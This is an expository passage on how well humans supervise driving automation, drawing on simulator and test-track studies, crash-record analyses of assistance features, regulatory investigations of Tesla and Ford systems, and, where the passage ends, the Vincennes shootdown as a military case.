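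Drivers gave these ratings after they knew the outcome, and someone who has just hit a car may say "I trusted it" as an excuse, so Pipkorn and colleagues treat the link between trust and crashing only as an association. The recordings also support the explanation, and they don't depend on what drivers said. About a third of those who crashed never touched the wheel, about half never began to steer, and none braked. Drivers who understood the danger but were slow should at least have tried to avoid it. The crash rates were also similar for the balloon car (27%) and the rubbish bag (28%), which suggests that drivers did not crash simply because they thought the bag was harmless. All 76 drivers were supervising, so the 28% crash rate does not show how many would have crashed while driving by hand.

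Requiring drivers to hold the wheel made no clear difference to how often they crashed. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold it crashed, compared with 12 of the other 46.

Attention did matter earlier in the drive. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) examined whether the behaviour of 54 of the same drivers in the preceding half-hour could predict a crash. Three patterns indicated a higher risk: looking at the road too little, staring too narrowly at its centre, and responding slowly to reminders. The most common was looking at the road too little, which applied to 70% of the drivers who crashed, even though their eyes were on the object at the end.

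Like eye-tracking data, a military log of an analyst opening an image shows that the analyst could have seen the evidence, but not that the analyst was still considering whether the machine might be wrong.

### Sharing the steering or trading it

If drivers fail to act because they expect the car to do so, designers could build cars in which the driver never stops acting. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) debate this idea in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*. In traded control, either the driver or the car performs a task, and one hands over to the other. Examples are lane centring that switches off when the driver turns the wheel, and automatic emergency braking. In shared control, both act at the same time. De Winter and colleagues discuss haptic shared control, in which the driver feels the car's steering as a force on the wheel and can follow it or push against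 it. If the driver lets go, the car keeps its lane poorly. Warnings do not count as shared control, because the driver alone acts.

Abbink argues that the driver and the automation should share the steering as long as the driver is responsible for correcting the car. His best evidence is a 2008 simulator experiment by Flemisch and colleagues in which the steering support failed silently just before a curve. Drivers who had shared the steering stayed in their lane, while all those who had handed it over left the road. The drivers who shared the steering had less to take over because their hands were already on the wheel and they were already doing part of the steering.

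De Winter objects that a complete failure at the worst moment is rare, and that sharing control brings little benefit on an ordinary journey. In one simulator study, drivers on a narrow road were on average 8.7 centimetres from the centre of the lane when steering by hand and 7.4 centimetres with shared control. But they drove faster with shared control, at 113 km/h instead of 106, which lengthens the braking distance by about 15%. The experimenters could prevent this by weakening the guidance above a set speed. De Winter adds that steering with guidance may erode a driver's skill, since research on how people learn movements has found that physical guidance can hamper learning. Nobody has compared the long-term effects of the two designs.

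De Winter's other argument concerns emergencies. Bhardwaj and colleagues (2020) had drivers in a simulator avoid a pedestrian with different kinds of automated steering, some of which were set to steer into oncoming traffic. De Winter applied their collision rates to a system that is right in 99% of emergencies and dangerously wrong in 1%. In 1,000 emergencies, traded control would lead to 10 collisions, shared control with strong guidance to 55, and shared control with weak guidance to 228. Shared control does worse because it still depends on the driver steering correctly. He estimates that traded control would lead to fewer collisions even if the automation were wrong in a quarter of emergencies.

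This calculation counts only real emergencies. The hypothetical collision warning system described earlier gave about ten false alarms for each correct warning. If a car took over the steering that often without need, it could cause more crashes than it prevented, especially since traded control in Bhardwaj's simulator disconnected the steering wheel. De Winter's case is stronger for automatic braking, because braking unnecessarily is less dangerous than swerving into oncoming traffic. Abbink accepts emergency braking but wants to leave it out of the debate because it acts only when a human no longer can. De Winter says this removes the best counterexample. They mainly disagree about continuous steering, for which emergency experiments provide little evidence.

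Few experiments have directly compared traded control with shared control. Petermeijer cites a test-track study in which the same software, under both designs, steered a car uncomfortably close to a parked one. Under traded control, drivers switched the automation off by taking over. They preferred shared control, which let them correct the car without switching the automation off, although they had to push against the wheel.

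Petermeijer also sees little evidence that holding the wheel keeps a driver's attention on the road. The results of Victor's experiment support his doubt only partly, because the drivers held a wheel that the car turned without their help. Petermeijer suggests that driver and car trade control on simple roads where the car can give long notice, and share it where the environment is more complex and the system's limits are hard to define. Mercedes-Benz's motorway system, for example, gave drivers ten seconds to take over and worked only up to 60 km/h. Petermeijer's proposal is plausible, but he presents it as a hypothesis.

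Better displays may make drivers less likely to resist automated steering guidance. In *Complementing Automotive Haptic Shared Control with Visual Feedback for Obstacle Avoidance*, Vreugdenhil (2019) tested 26 drivers in a simulator. Guidance through the wheel helped them respond to obstacles faster and with less effort. He then added curves on the view of the road that showed which paths the car could physically take. A curve turned red if following it would soon take the car off the road. With this display, drivers performed the manoeuvre better and resisted the guidance less. They could not brake, so the experiment shows only how the display affects steering.

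### Who steers when a lane change is dangerous

*Design and Evaluation of Semi-automated Steering Interventions for Avoiding Collisions* (Alzamili, 2020) compared two ways of stopping a driver from changing lanes into another vehicle. In a simulator, 48 drivers had to overtake a slower car. For half of them, the steering wheel became much harder to turn when the system detected a vehicle beside them, but they could overpower the resistance. For the other half, the system disconnected the wheel and kept the car in its lane until the danger had passed, though they could still brake.

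Each driver met two hazards that the system could detect and two that it could not. The drivers did not know the system's limits. One of the hazards it could not detect was a fast car coming from behind. The other was a car in front that stopped suddenly after the system had correctly reacted to a motorcycle in the next lane. The table shows the number of collisions in 48 critical events for each system and type of hazard.

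| Hazard and collision | Resisting wheel | Automatic steering |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable, with a vehicle in the next lane | 6 | 0 |
| Detectable, with the car in front | 1 | 3 |
| Not detectable, with a vehicle in the next lane | 23 | 20 |
| Not detectable, with the car in front | 9 | 20 |

Automatic steering prevented every side collision it was designed for. But when drivers faced a hazard it was not designed for, more than twice as many hit the car in front, a statistically significant difference. When that car stopped suddenly, braking alone could hardly prevent a crash, and these drivers could not steer while the system held the lane. They also braked later than drivers with the resisting wheel, perhaps because the automatic action distracted them.

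The resisting wheel led to 7 collisions with detectable hazards and 32 with undetectable ones, compared with 3 and 40 for automatic steering. At these rates, automatic steering causes fewer collisions overall if less than a third of hazards are undetectable, although there were too few collisions to set this threshold precisely. In the experiment, half the hazards were undetectable, which is probably a far higher share than on the road. Tests containing only the expected hazards favour automatic steering because they leave out the undetectable hazards, where it does worse.

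### Displays that help drivers supervise

Designers can also try to keep supervising drivers informed through the interface, without giving them part of the steering. Van den Beukel, van der Voort and Eger (2016), in *Supporting the changing driver's task*, compared three designs in a simulator. The simplest gave only warning sounds. The second showed the system's status and warnings behind the steering wheel. The third used lights to direct the driver's attention to places outside the car and vibrated the seat when the driver had to intervene.

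The lights helped drivers detect hazards and made them more aware of the situation in some scenarios. But neither of the more elaborate designs helped them intervene better than the sounds alone did. Van den Beukel and colleagues suspect that drivers found the combination of signals in the third design annoying. They conclude that drivers need different kinds of help for supervising and for intervening. This fits the test-track recordings, in which drivers noticed the obstacle but did not act.

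The time drivers have to react may matter more than the form of the signal. In an earlier experiment by two of the same researchers, drivers who had not been controlling the car followed about 1.5 seconds behind another vehicle. They failed to avoid a broken-down vehicle in 47.5% of cases. Another research group found that a simple warning 5 to 7 seconds ahead was enough for drivers to avoid a stationary object, even if they had not been watching the road.

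### Hands-free systems in 2026

Newer European rules allow some cars to monitor the driver's eyes instead of the hands, so that drivers can let go of the wheel. Monitoring the eyes measures attention better, but letting go removes the driver's physical link to the steering. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* cites several studies in which drivers of hands-free cars looked less at both the centre of the road and places where danger might appear.

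Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, tested 48 drivers in a moving simulator at the University of Leeds. Each drove through a simulated town both manually and hands-free, by day and after dark, and met pedestrians and oncoming cars that might cross their path. Most drivers reacted before a possible hazard became a real one when driving manually, but more often reacted only afterwards when using the automation. Drivers detected hazards later in the dark, but their response times did not change significantly.

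Drivers are unlikely to have waited because they expected the system to react, since the researchers had told them it would not respond to any hazards. The instructions may explain some of the waiting. Drivers had to keep the automation on as much as possible, and half of the pedestrians and cars stopped by themselves, so the researchers had partly asked drivers to wait and see whether a pedestrian would stop. On a real street, waiting would still use up some of the driver's time budget.

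In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), 45 people repeated a simulated journey home from work five times within two weeks. The hands-free car warned them if they looked away for more than 5 seconds at a time or for a total of 10 seconds within half a minute. Both experiments included silent failures, in which the car appeared to be working but did not respond to the traffic. The car otherwise drove faultlessly in one experiment, while in the other it sometimes reached its limits and prompted the driver to take over 4 seconds before switching off.

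Drivers who had experienced the announced limits trusted the car more appropriately, kept up their monitoring better and responded better to failures. Showing operators a few wrong diagnoses during training has a similar benefit. The two groups of drivers were in separate experiments, though, so they may have differed in other ways.

Nkusi and colleagues call the number of critical responses to silent failures alarming, given that the car had a modern monitoring system. Such responses are possible because the system lets a driver look away for just under 5 seconds without a warning, and at 50 km/h the car travels almost 70 metres in that time. The experiment also made distraction tempting by putting a tablet for quizzes and videos within reach and telling drivers to make the journey as comfortable as possible, but many commuters have a phone and want a comfortable journey too.

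### From the simulator to the road

In studies on public roads, drivers paid less attention the longer they had been using partial driving automation. Nkusi and colleagues cite four-week field trials on motorways and similar roads, in which the odds of distraction and of driving without hands on the wheel while the automation was on rose from week to week. The systems dated from 2017, before eye monitoring became common, so attention may decline more slowly in newer cars. Drivers may also have chosen safe moments to look away, in which case the risk rose less than the distraction.

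Trust seems to settle sooner, though in a field test of a simpler assistance system, 15 drivers' trust did not stabilise until the fifth drive. A single-session experiment may therefore test people before they trust the system as much as they eventually will. Victor's drivers had known the car for only half an hour, which is a reason to take his result seriously despite the artificial setting.

Some effects found in simulators are weaker in a real car. In simulators, drivers who have just taken over from automation often respond late and manoeuvre roughly, especially after a long period without driving. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022), in *Automation Aftereffects*, looked for these effects on a test track, using a system that let drivers play a game until it signalled them to take over. All 17 drivers took over well before a row of traffic cones that marked roadworks, and none crashed.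 After either 4.5 or 14 minutes of automation, they began to steer no later than when they had driven manually throughout, although their speed and acceleration were slightly higher.

This may be due as much to the easier task as to the use of a real car. The drivers received the request 9 to 11 seconds before the first cone, at about 70 km/h, whereas simulator studies often have drivers approach a broken-down vehicle at more than 100 km/h. They had also practised the manoeuvre by hand before trying it after automation. The result does not contradict Victor's, because these drivers received a clear request to act, while those who hit the balloon car had to realise for themselves that their own car would not act.

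Whether holding the wheel helps seems to depend on what goes wrong. In Victor's experiment, it did not help drivers avoid an object ahead. But Lee and colleagues cite a recent study in which drivers with their hands on the wheel reacted faster to silent failures than hands-free drivers. In another experiment, drivers who ignored reminders to watch the road were told to hold the wheel, and they coped better when the car drifted out of its lane. Drivers can feel a steering error through the wheel, but they cannot feel that the car is heading straight towards an obstacle.

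## Crash records of cars with driver assistance

Researchers use police reports and insurance claims to estimate how many crashes driver assistance prevents on ordinary journeys, because experiments with staged emergencies cannot show this. These records cover millions of cars but rarely show whether a system was switched on. Investigators can sometimes recover that and other details from the car's own data, but only for one crash at a time.

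Most of the large US studies come from two groups. One is made up of the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which works mainly with police reports, and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which analyses insurance claims. The other is the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers pool their data with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) matched 98 million cars from nine carmakers with police reports from 16 states.

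### How to count crashes that did not happen

Crashes that automatic emergency braking (AEB) prevents go unreported, so researchers compare cars that have a feature with cars that lack it. One group may drive more than the other, which would make raw crash counts misleading. PARTS therefore uses quasi-induced exposure, which compares the crashes a feature should prevent with control crashes it should not affect. The control crashes serve as a measure of how much the cars were on the road. For AEB, the relevant crashes are those in which the car hit the vehicle in front, and the control crashes are those in which another vehicle hit it from behind.

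odds ratio = (relevant ÷ control crashes, with the feature) ÷ (relevant ÷ control crashes, without it)

effectiveness = 1 − odds ratio

Cars with automatic emergency braking (AEB) hit the vehicle in front 115,248 times and were struck from behind 364,432 times, a ratio of 0.32. For cars without AEB, the numbers were 467,649 and 618,350, a ratio of 0.76. The odds ratio is 0.42, which suggests that AEB prevents 58% of crashes into the vehicle in front.

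Part of this difference has other causes. PARTS uses a statistical model to adjust for the driver's age and sex, alcohol, distraction, weather, light, speed limit, type of vehicle and model year. It also makes a separate correction for cars from 2020 onwards, because hardly any of them lack AEB and newer cars tend to crash less. These adjustments reduce the estimate to 49%. They change the estimates for the other features far more, as can be seen by comparing the raw crash counts with the published results.

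| Feature | Relevant crash | Raw reduction | Adjusted reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEB | Hitting the vehicle in front | 58% | 49% (48 to 50) |
| Pedestrian AEB | Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | 26% | 9% (3 to 14) |
| Lane departure warning only | Leaving the road | 8% | 2% (−1 to 5) |
| Warning and lane keeping assistance | Leaving the road | 32% | 5% (3 to 8) |
| Warning, lane keeping and centring | Leaving the road | 40% | 4% (1 to 8) |

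The intervals reflect chance but not errors in the adjustments. The estimated effect of AEB would still be large if the adjustments were somewhat wrong. For lane centring, the adjustments remove nine tenths of the raw difference, so a small error in them could double the remaining effect or eliminate it.

The method would also overstate the benefit of AEB if the system often braked without need, because more cars would be struck from behind and the formula would count these extra control crashes as a benefit. PARTS (2025) checked for this using the distance that cars had travelled and found that cars with AEB were struck from behind as often as cars without it, or less often. On this account, the 49% is therefore more likely to be slightly too low than too high. The check also suggests that unnecessary braking does not cause enough rear-end crashes to show up in the totals.

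Control crashes are a poorer guide to how carefully people drive, since even a careful driver can be hit from behind at a red light. If careful people are more likely to buy a safety feature, some of the benefit of their caution will be attributed to the feature. Adjusting for distraction can do little to correct this, because police usually leave a driver's phone use out of crash reports, as IIHS reported in August 2026.

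The PARTS data show which features a car had when it left the factory, but not whether they were on at the time of the crash. The results therefore describe the effect of having a feature, which is smaller than the effect of using it if many drivers switch it off. To keep each company's results anonymous, PARTS publishes only averages across several carmakers, so a single figure may combine good and poor systems.

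Insurance claims include minor crashes that are never reported to the police, but they contain less detail about what happened. How often owners file claims is a better measure of safety than how much each claim costs, because expensive sensors can raise the cost of a repair even if the crash was no worse. IIHS's *How crash avoidance tech simultaneously raises and slashes repair costs* (2026) describes an HLDI comparison in which claims for damage to the insured car cost about 10% more for cars with a bundle of assistance features.

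### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) has the largest and most certain effect of the features that PARTS studied, and newer versions work better. Cars with AEB had 46% fewer front-to-rear crashes than cars without it in model years 2015–2017, and 52% fewer in model years 2021–2023.

PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) used the same data to examine injuries. AEB reduced crashes with at least a moderate injury by 55%, but those with a serious or fatal injury by only 42% (36 to 47). PARTS suggests that the worst crashes more often involve very high speeds or drunk drivers. The police reports cannot show whether AEB prevented a crash or only made it mild enough to fall into a lower injury category. For moderate or worse injuries, the estimate rose from 49% in the oldest group of cars to 59% in the newest.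 The report calls this increase statistically significant in one passage but not in another.

The braking was less effective in the dark, on wet roads, on bends and at junctions. It also prevented fewer crashes into motorcycles, buses and lorries than into cars. It was less effective on roads with low speed limits, although the stopping-distance calculation suggests that late braking should work best at low speed. This may be because such roads have more junctions, where vehicles cross or turn and a collision is harder to predict.

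All the cars with AEB in the PARTS data also had a collision warning, so the 49% includes crashes that drivers avoided by responding to the warning themselves. An earlier IIHS study, which Jessica Cicchino published in 2017, separated the effects of warnings and braking. Cars with only a warning had 27% fewer front-to-rear crashes, and cars with both a warning and automatic braking had 50% fewer. The warning leaves the decision to the driver. Adding automatic braking for when the driver did not respond in time roughly doubled the benefit.

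The newest claims study gives a much smaller figure for AEB. HLDI compared Mazdas from 2015–2023 and found 13% fewer claims for damage to other people's property among cars with AEB as their only driver-assistance feature, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026). The two results are compatible because these claims also cover scrapes in car parks and many other accidents. If about a quarter of the claims came from hitting the vehicle in front, halving those crashes would reduce all claims by about 13%.

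According to Mazda (2026), cars with the fullest bundle of features had 39% fewer property damage claims and 21% fewer injury claims. The bundle added pedestrian detection, adaptive cruise control, lane departure prevention, automatic braking in reverse and an alert for inattentive drivers. But these extra features do not account for the whole difference. The Truth About Cars' *Auto Insurance Institute Claims More Tech Means More Safety* points out that the larger bundles came on newer cars, which also had better versions of the basic features.

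### Pedestrians by day and by night

The evidence that AEB protects pedestrians, more than 7,000 of whom die on US roads each year, is less consistent. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022) reports that cars with pedestrian AEB had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes and 30% fewer pedestrian crashes with injuries, but that the system made no difference at night on roads without streetlights. The underlying paper, *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk* (Cicchino, 2022), compared cars of the same models with and without the feature. It used both quasi-induced exposure and crashes per insured year, so the result does not depend on a single measure of exposure.

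Unlit roads at night accounted for 14% of US pedestrian crashes in 2020 but 36% of the fatal ones. If pedestrian AEB prevented a third of crashes in daylight and under streetlights but none on unlit roads, it would prevent about 29% of all pedestrian crashes, close to the IIHS result. It would prevent only about 21% of the fatal ones, even if it worked equally well against the most severe impacts.

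PARTS estimated a 9% reduction, and its whole interval lies below the 27% that IIHS found. The raw PARTS counts give a 26% reduction, so the choice of cars and the adjustments may explain much of the gap. For fatal and serious crashes, PARTS estimated a 10% reduction, with an interval from 1.5% to 18%. Newer systems seemed to do better, but the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.065).

PARTS did not identify any difference between day and night either. This does not refute the IIHS finding, because the PARTS data included only 4,168 pedestrian crashes of cars with the feature, and the strict statistical criterion can miss real differences. Tests also point to a problem in the dark. Streetsblog USA's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025) reports that in trials by the motoring organisation AAA, recent systems failed to detect an adult-sized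 dummy about 40% of the time after dark. The car is thus most likely to miss a pedestrian on unlit roads, where a driver who relies on it also sees least.

### Lane functions, blind spots and the off switch

A lane departure warning alone had no statistically significant effect on crashes in which cars left the road. Adding lane keeping assistance reduced these crashes by 5%, and those with at least a moderate injury by 9%. Unlike AEB, these features did not measurably improve between older and newer cars.

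The control crashes are also less suitable here. Cars tend to leave the road in rural areas with high speed limits, whereas they are more often struck from behind in dense traffic. An owner who moves from the city to the country may therefore have more road-departure crashes and be struck from behind less often, regardless of the car's driver assistance.

Drivers switch lane functions off more often than other assistance functions. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, cites observations that only about half of drivers keep lane departure prevention turned on, even in cars that remember the setting. Drivers of the 2017–2019 Nissan Rogue had to switch it on for every journey, which probably reduced its use further. If half the drivers in the PARTS data had the function off, and both halves were equally likely to drift off the road, a 5% reduction across all equipped cars would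 mean a 10% reduction for those who used it. Even then, lane keeping would prevent a far smaller share of its target crashes than AEB does.

A driver who finds the warning tone or the tug on the wheel annoying may well have had many false alarms. If the driver then switches the function off, it protects nobody in that car, however well it would have worked in a real emergency.

Blind-spot warnings leave the whole response to the driver but seem to work better than lane departure warnings. HLDI's *Mazda collision avoidance features*, an older analysis, found significantly fewer property damage claims for cars with blind-spot warnings. Cicchino estimated in 2018 that they reduced lane-change crashes by 14%, with an interval from 2% to 24%. They may work better because they come when a driver is about to change lanes, and is therefore awake, waiting for information and able to stay in the lane,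 while a lane departure warning often reaches someone who is asleep, drunk or looking elsewhere.

### Partial driving automation

Partial driving automation might prevent crashes by keeping a steady following distance and lane position before an emergency arises. To test this, researchers have to compare cars that have it with cars that have AEB and lane keeping but not partial automation, because cars with partial automation usually have all three. Cicchino did this for Nissan Rogues from 2017–2019 and BMWs from 2013–2017. She used police reports from 17 states and estimated the distance driven from odometer readings.

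On motorways and similar roads, Rogues with partial automation had about a quarter fewer crashes than Rogues with only the crash avoidance features. Cicchino then looked at roads with speed limits of 35 mph (56 km/h) or less, where drivers seldom use partial automation and it steers only when the car is following another vehicle. If partial automation were responsible for the difference in crashes, that difference should have nearly disappeared on these roads.

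| Change in crash rate of Nissan Rogues with partial automation | Motorways | Roads up to 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting the vehicle in front, compared with AEB alone | −26% (−45 to 0) | −43% (−59 to −20) |
| Leaving the lane, compared with lane features alone | −25% (−44 to 0) | −31% (−49 to −7) |

The difference was larger on the slow roads. Cicchino concluded that something else about these cars or their owners may explain it. Better headlights are one possible explanation, since the cars' advantage in staying in the lane was greatest at night. On BMWs, partial automation did not significantly reduce lane departure crashes on any type of road. She found "no convincing evidence" that partial automation prevents crashes and advised people to regard it as a convenience.

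Her check has a weakness, which she partly acknowledges. The odometer records how far a car has gone but not on which roads. If owners of cars with partial automation drive more on motorways and less in town, they will have fewer crashes in town for that reason alone, and their motorway crash rate will look worse than it is. The result therefore shows that the motorway figures alone would have been poor evidence of a benefit, but it does not prove that the system has none.

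A small benefit would also be hard to detect. In data from General Motors cars with Super Cruise, a hands-free system, drivers of 28% of the cars never used it on roads where it was available, and the others used it for 40% of the distance on average. If Super Cruise prevented a fifth of the relevant crashes while it was on, equipped cars as a group would have only about 6% fewer of those crashes. Cicchino's analysis of Rogues leaving the lane on motorways included 69 crashes of cars with partial automation, too few to detect such an effect.

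Other comparisons have not found a clear benefit from partial automation either. In HLDI's claims data, BMWs with AEB had 13% fewer property damage claims than BMWs without it, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer. Adding partial automation brought no further reduction. The extra reduction with cruise control may not come from cruise control itself, because those BMWs also had a better AEB system that used a camera as well as radar. IIHS notes that claims data do not include the type of road or whether the system was on, so claims from low-speed accidents could hide a benefit on motorways. But a study limited to motorway crashes of cars with Super Cruise found no meaningful difference.

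The later PARTS results do not change this picture much. Compared with cars without any lane feature, cars with lane centring left the road 4% less often, and cars with only warning and lane keeping 5% less often. For serious and fatal crashes, only the cars with centring showed a statistically significant reduction, of 12%, but the interval is wide, from 1% to 21%. Only some of those cars combined centring with speed control, so the 12% figure does not isolate the effect of partial automation.

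Partial automation could prevent only a small share of crashes in any case. In 2021, 6% of police-reported crashes in the United States were on interstate motorways and of a kind it might prevent. If drivers used it for half their motorway travel, it could prevent at most 3% of all crashes, and automatic emergency braking and lane keeping already prevent some of those. Drivers also look away from the road more often while supervising the automation, so its net effect could be zero or even harmful.

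### What carmakers claim per mile

Tesla publishes much more favourable figures. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot, its partial automation system, and one for every 993,000 miles its cars drove without it. These figures make driving with Autopilot appear more than six times as safe.

Much of this difference could come from the type of road. According to Cicchino, interstates carried 26% of US traffic in 2021 but had 10% of the crashes, so their crash rate per mile was about a third of the rate elsewhere. If drivers used Autopilot only on interstates, the Autopilot miles would look about three times as safe even if the system had no effect on safety. Goodall (2024), whose work Cicchino cites, adjusted Tesla's earlier figures for the amount of motorway driving and found that crash rates with and without Autopilot were closer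 than Tesla had reported.

Drivers also choose when to use the system. They are less likely to switch it on for a winding road, and they may take over when it starts to snow. The dangerous miles then count as manual driving. Tesla counts a crash against Autopilot if the driver switched it off within the five seconds before the crash. This rule prevents the most obvious distortion, but it cannot correct for a driver who took over ten minutes earlier because the road looked icy.

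The average American car in Tesla's comparison is also older and often lacks AEB, so a Tesla would probably do better even without Autopilot. Tesla's crash count and the national one may cover different crashes. Tesla counts those in which an airbag or another restraint was triggered, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that police report. Researchers would need Tesla's mileage broken down by road, weather and driver, and a record of every crash on those miles, to judge Autopilot itself.

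Other carmakers rely on outside researchers for such claims. CBT News' *GM study links advanced safety tech to lower crash and injury rates* describes a study by General Motors and the University of Michigan, which found that GM's assistance features significantly reduced several common types of crash across millions of vehicles. Independent confirmation would be desirable because GM was involved, but comparing crash types can at least address differences in the roads driven.

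### The Autopilot investigation and its recall

NHTSA can require a carmaker to hand over crash data and can press for a recall if it finds a safety defect. Its main investigation of Autopilot began in 2021, after several Teslas had hit emergency vehicles parked on the road, and ended in April 2024. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. It set aside about half, for example because another vehicle was at fault or the data were insufficient, and sorted the remaining 467 into three groups:

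- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.
- In 145, the car left the road where the surface was slippery.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering.

The frontal crashes killed 14 people. In 59 crashes, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of those for at least ten. An alert driver travelling at 100 km/h on a dry road can stop in time if the hazard appears a little over three seconds before the car would hit it, so these drivers had enough time. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's measures to keep drivers engaged were too weak given how freely drivers could use the system.

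The third group of crashes reflects the weakness of lane centring that stays off after the driver turns the wheel. A driver who has not noticed that it is off would benefit from paying more attention to the road, but a clearer signal that it has switched off would help sooner.

Tesla recalled more than two million cars in December 2023 and sent them a software update with more prominent warnings and more checks on the driver. When NHTSA closed the main investigation, it opened another into whether the update was enough. It knew of 20 crashes involving cars that had received the update. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it, so the drivers who most needed the restrictions could avoid them.

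Twenty crashes do not prove that the update failed, because judging its effect would require knowing how far the updated cars had driven with Autopilot and how many crashes they would have had without the update. NHTSA can still act on such cases, because in a defect investigation it determines whether a design creates an unreasonable risk, and showing how the design leads to crashes can be enough to establish that.

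### Single crashes in detail

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, has reconstructed several crashes second by second. Two of them involved opposite kinds of machine error.

| Crash | What the car did | What the driver was doing | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culver City, California, January 2018: a Tesla hits a parked fire engine at about 50 km/h | Warned half a second before impact and did not brake | Had not had hands detected on the wheel for almost four minutes | 3 to 4 seconds after the car ahead changed lanes |
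| Mountain View, California, March 2018: a Tesla hits a motorway barrier at about 114 km/h | Steered out of its lane towards the barrier and sped up, without a warning | Probably playing a game on a phone; no hands detected for the last 6 seconds | About 6 seconds after the car began to leave its lane |

In Culver City the Tesla was following another car, which moved aside and revealed the fire engine. Victor and colleagues staged almost the same event on their test track, where more than a quarter of drivers crashed. At 50 km/h, a driver who reacts within 1.5 seconds can stop in time if the obstacle comes into view 2.4 seconds before the predicted collision, so an attentive driver in Culver City could have avoided the crash, although the warning came much too late to help.

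In Mountain View, Autopilot itself created the danger. The driver had complained about the car's steering at the same place on earlier journeys. He died despite knowing about the fault, because he was not watching when it recurred.

Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped motorways while a camera checks that they are watching the road. In February and March 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using it hit stationary cars at night, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, and killed three people. The NTSB investigated both crashes. NHTSA opened its own investigation and reported in January 2025 that the cruise control was designed not to respond to stationary objects at 62 mph (100 km/h) or more, to prevent false alarms. Ford thus accepted missed obstacles at the speeds where they do most harm in order to reduce false alarms.

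That design relies on the driver to avoid stationary obstacles. At 70 mph (113 km/h), a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds needs about 108 metres to stop. Dipped headlights may not show an unlit car that far ahead, so even an attentive driver could see it too late. Prosecutors charged the driver in Philadelphia with driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs. An eye-tracking camera can confirm that a driver is facing the road, but a drunk driver can look ahead and still react slowly.

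Crash statistics would hardly reveal any of this. A police report may state that a Ford hit a stationary car in the dark, but not that its software was programmed to ignore such cars. Investigations of single crashes, however, cannot show how often a system fails or how many crashes it prevents. The NTSB does not investigate cases in which a driver looked up in time or AEB stopped a distracted driver's car. AEB alone roughly halves one of the most common types of crash, but anyone who read only the NTSB's reports would think that driver assistance makes cars more dangerous.

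### Full Self-Driving (Supervised)

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) extends partial automation to city streets, where it turns at junctions and responds to traffic lights. Despite its name, it is an SAE Level 2 system, so the driver has to watch constantly.

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The agency set out to determine whether the driver-assistance system can detect when visibility is too poor for its cameras and respond appropriately. If it cannot, the car gives no warning, and the driver has to recognize from the view through the windscreen that the cameras may not be working well enough.

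In October 2025, NHTSA opened a second investigation, into traffic violations, that covers about 2.9 million cars. The agency had 58 reports, including some of cars that drove through red lights or entered oncoming lanes. It also set out to examine whether drivers had any warning of what the car was about to do and enough time to prevent it.

A driver supervising a car has little time to notice that it is failing to stop for a red light. The driver expects the car to brake and cannot tell that it won't until it has passed the point where it normally starts braking. Suppose a car approaching at 50 km/h usually starts to brake gently, at 2 metres per second squared, about 48 metres before the line. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard will travel 21 metres before braking and 12 metres while braking. That leaves 15 metres, or just over a second, to decide that the car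 has made a mistake, so a driver who takes two seconds to decide will cross the line.

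## Cases from war

Cases from war can show how a review fails, but not how often it fails or how many mistakes it catches. Crash researchers can compare collisions with millions of ordinary journeys, but people outside an armed force cannot make a similar comparison for targeting because they do not know how many candidate targets the staff reviewed, rejected or struck by mistake. Military investigators often keep their findings secret. Officials who describe an inquiry to journalists usually do so anonymously, and some may have a reason to blame another office or a supplier. Journalists also hear about a decision mainly when it has killed the wrong people, not when an analyst notices that a building on a target list is a school and deletes the entry.

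Hindsight is another problem, because anyone who reads about a bombed school knows which of a thousand entries deserved a second look, while the staff didn't know this beforehand. The two older cases below involve simpler automation than today's AI, but the evidence about them is firmer because official investigators examined what the crews had seen and done, and published at least part of their findings.

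### The Vincennes and the airliner

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracks aircraft by radar, shows them on screens and records the data.

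Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's formal investigation in 1988, compared the recordings with what the crew had reported during the encounter. He supports only a weaker version of the claim, sometimes made, that Aegis had identified the airliner correctly and that the crew ignored it.

| | What the crew reported | What the system recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Descending | Climbing throughout |
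| Speed | Rising to about 450 knots | About 380 knots |
| Transponder | A military code that the crew linked to F-14s | A code of the kind airliners use |

Aegis thus measured the flight correctly, but a crew member had to identify the aircraft as an airliner or a fighter. The military code also came from a machine, the transponder reader. An operator had left it set to the area of the airfield, where it probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground.

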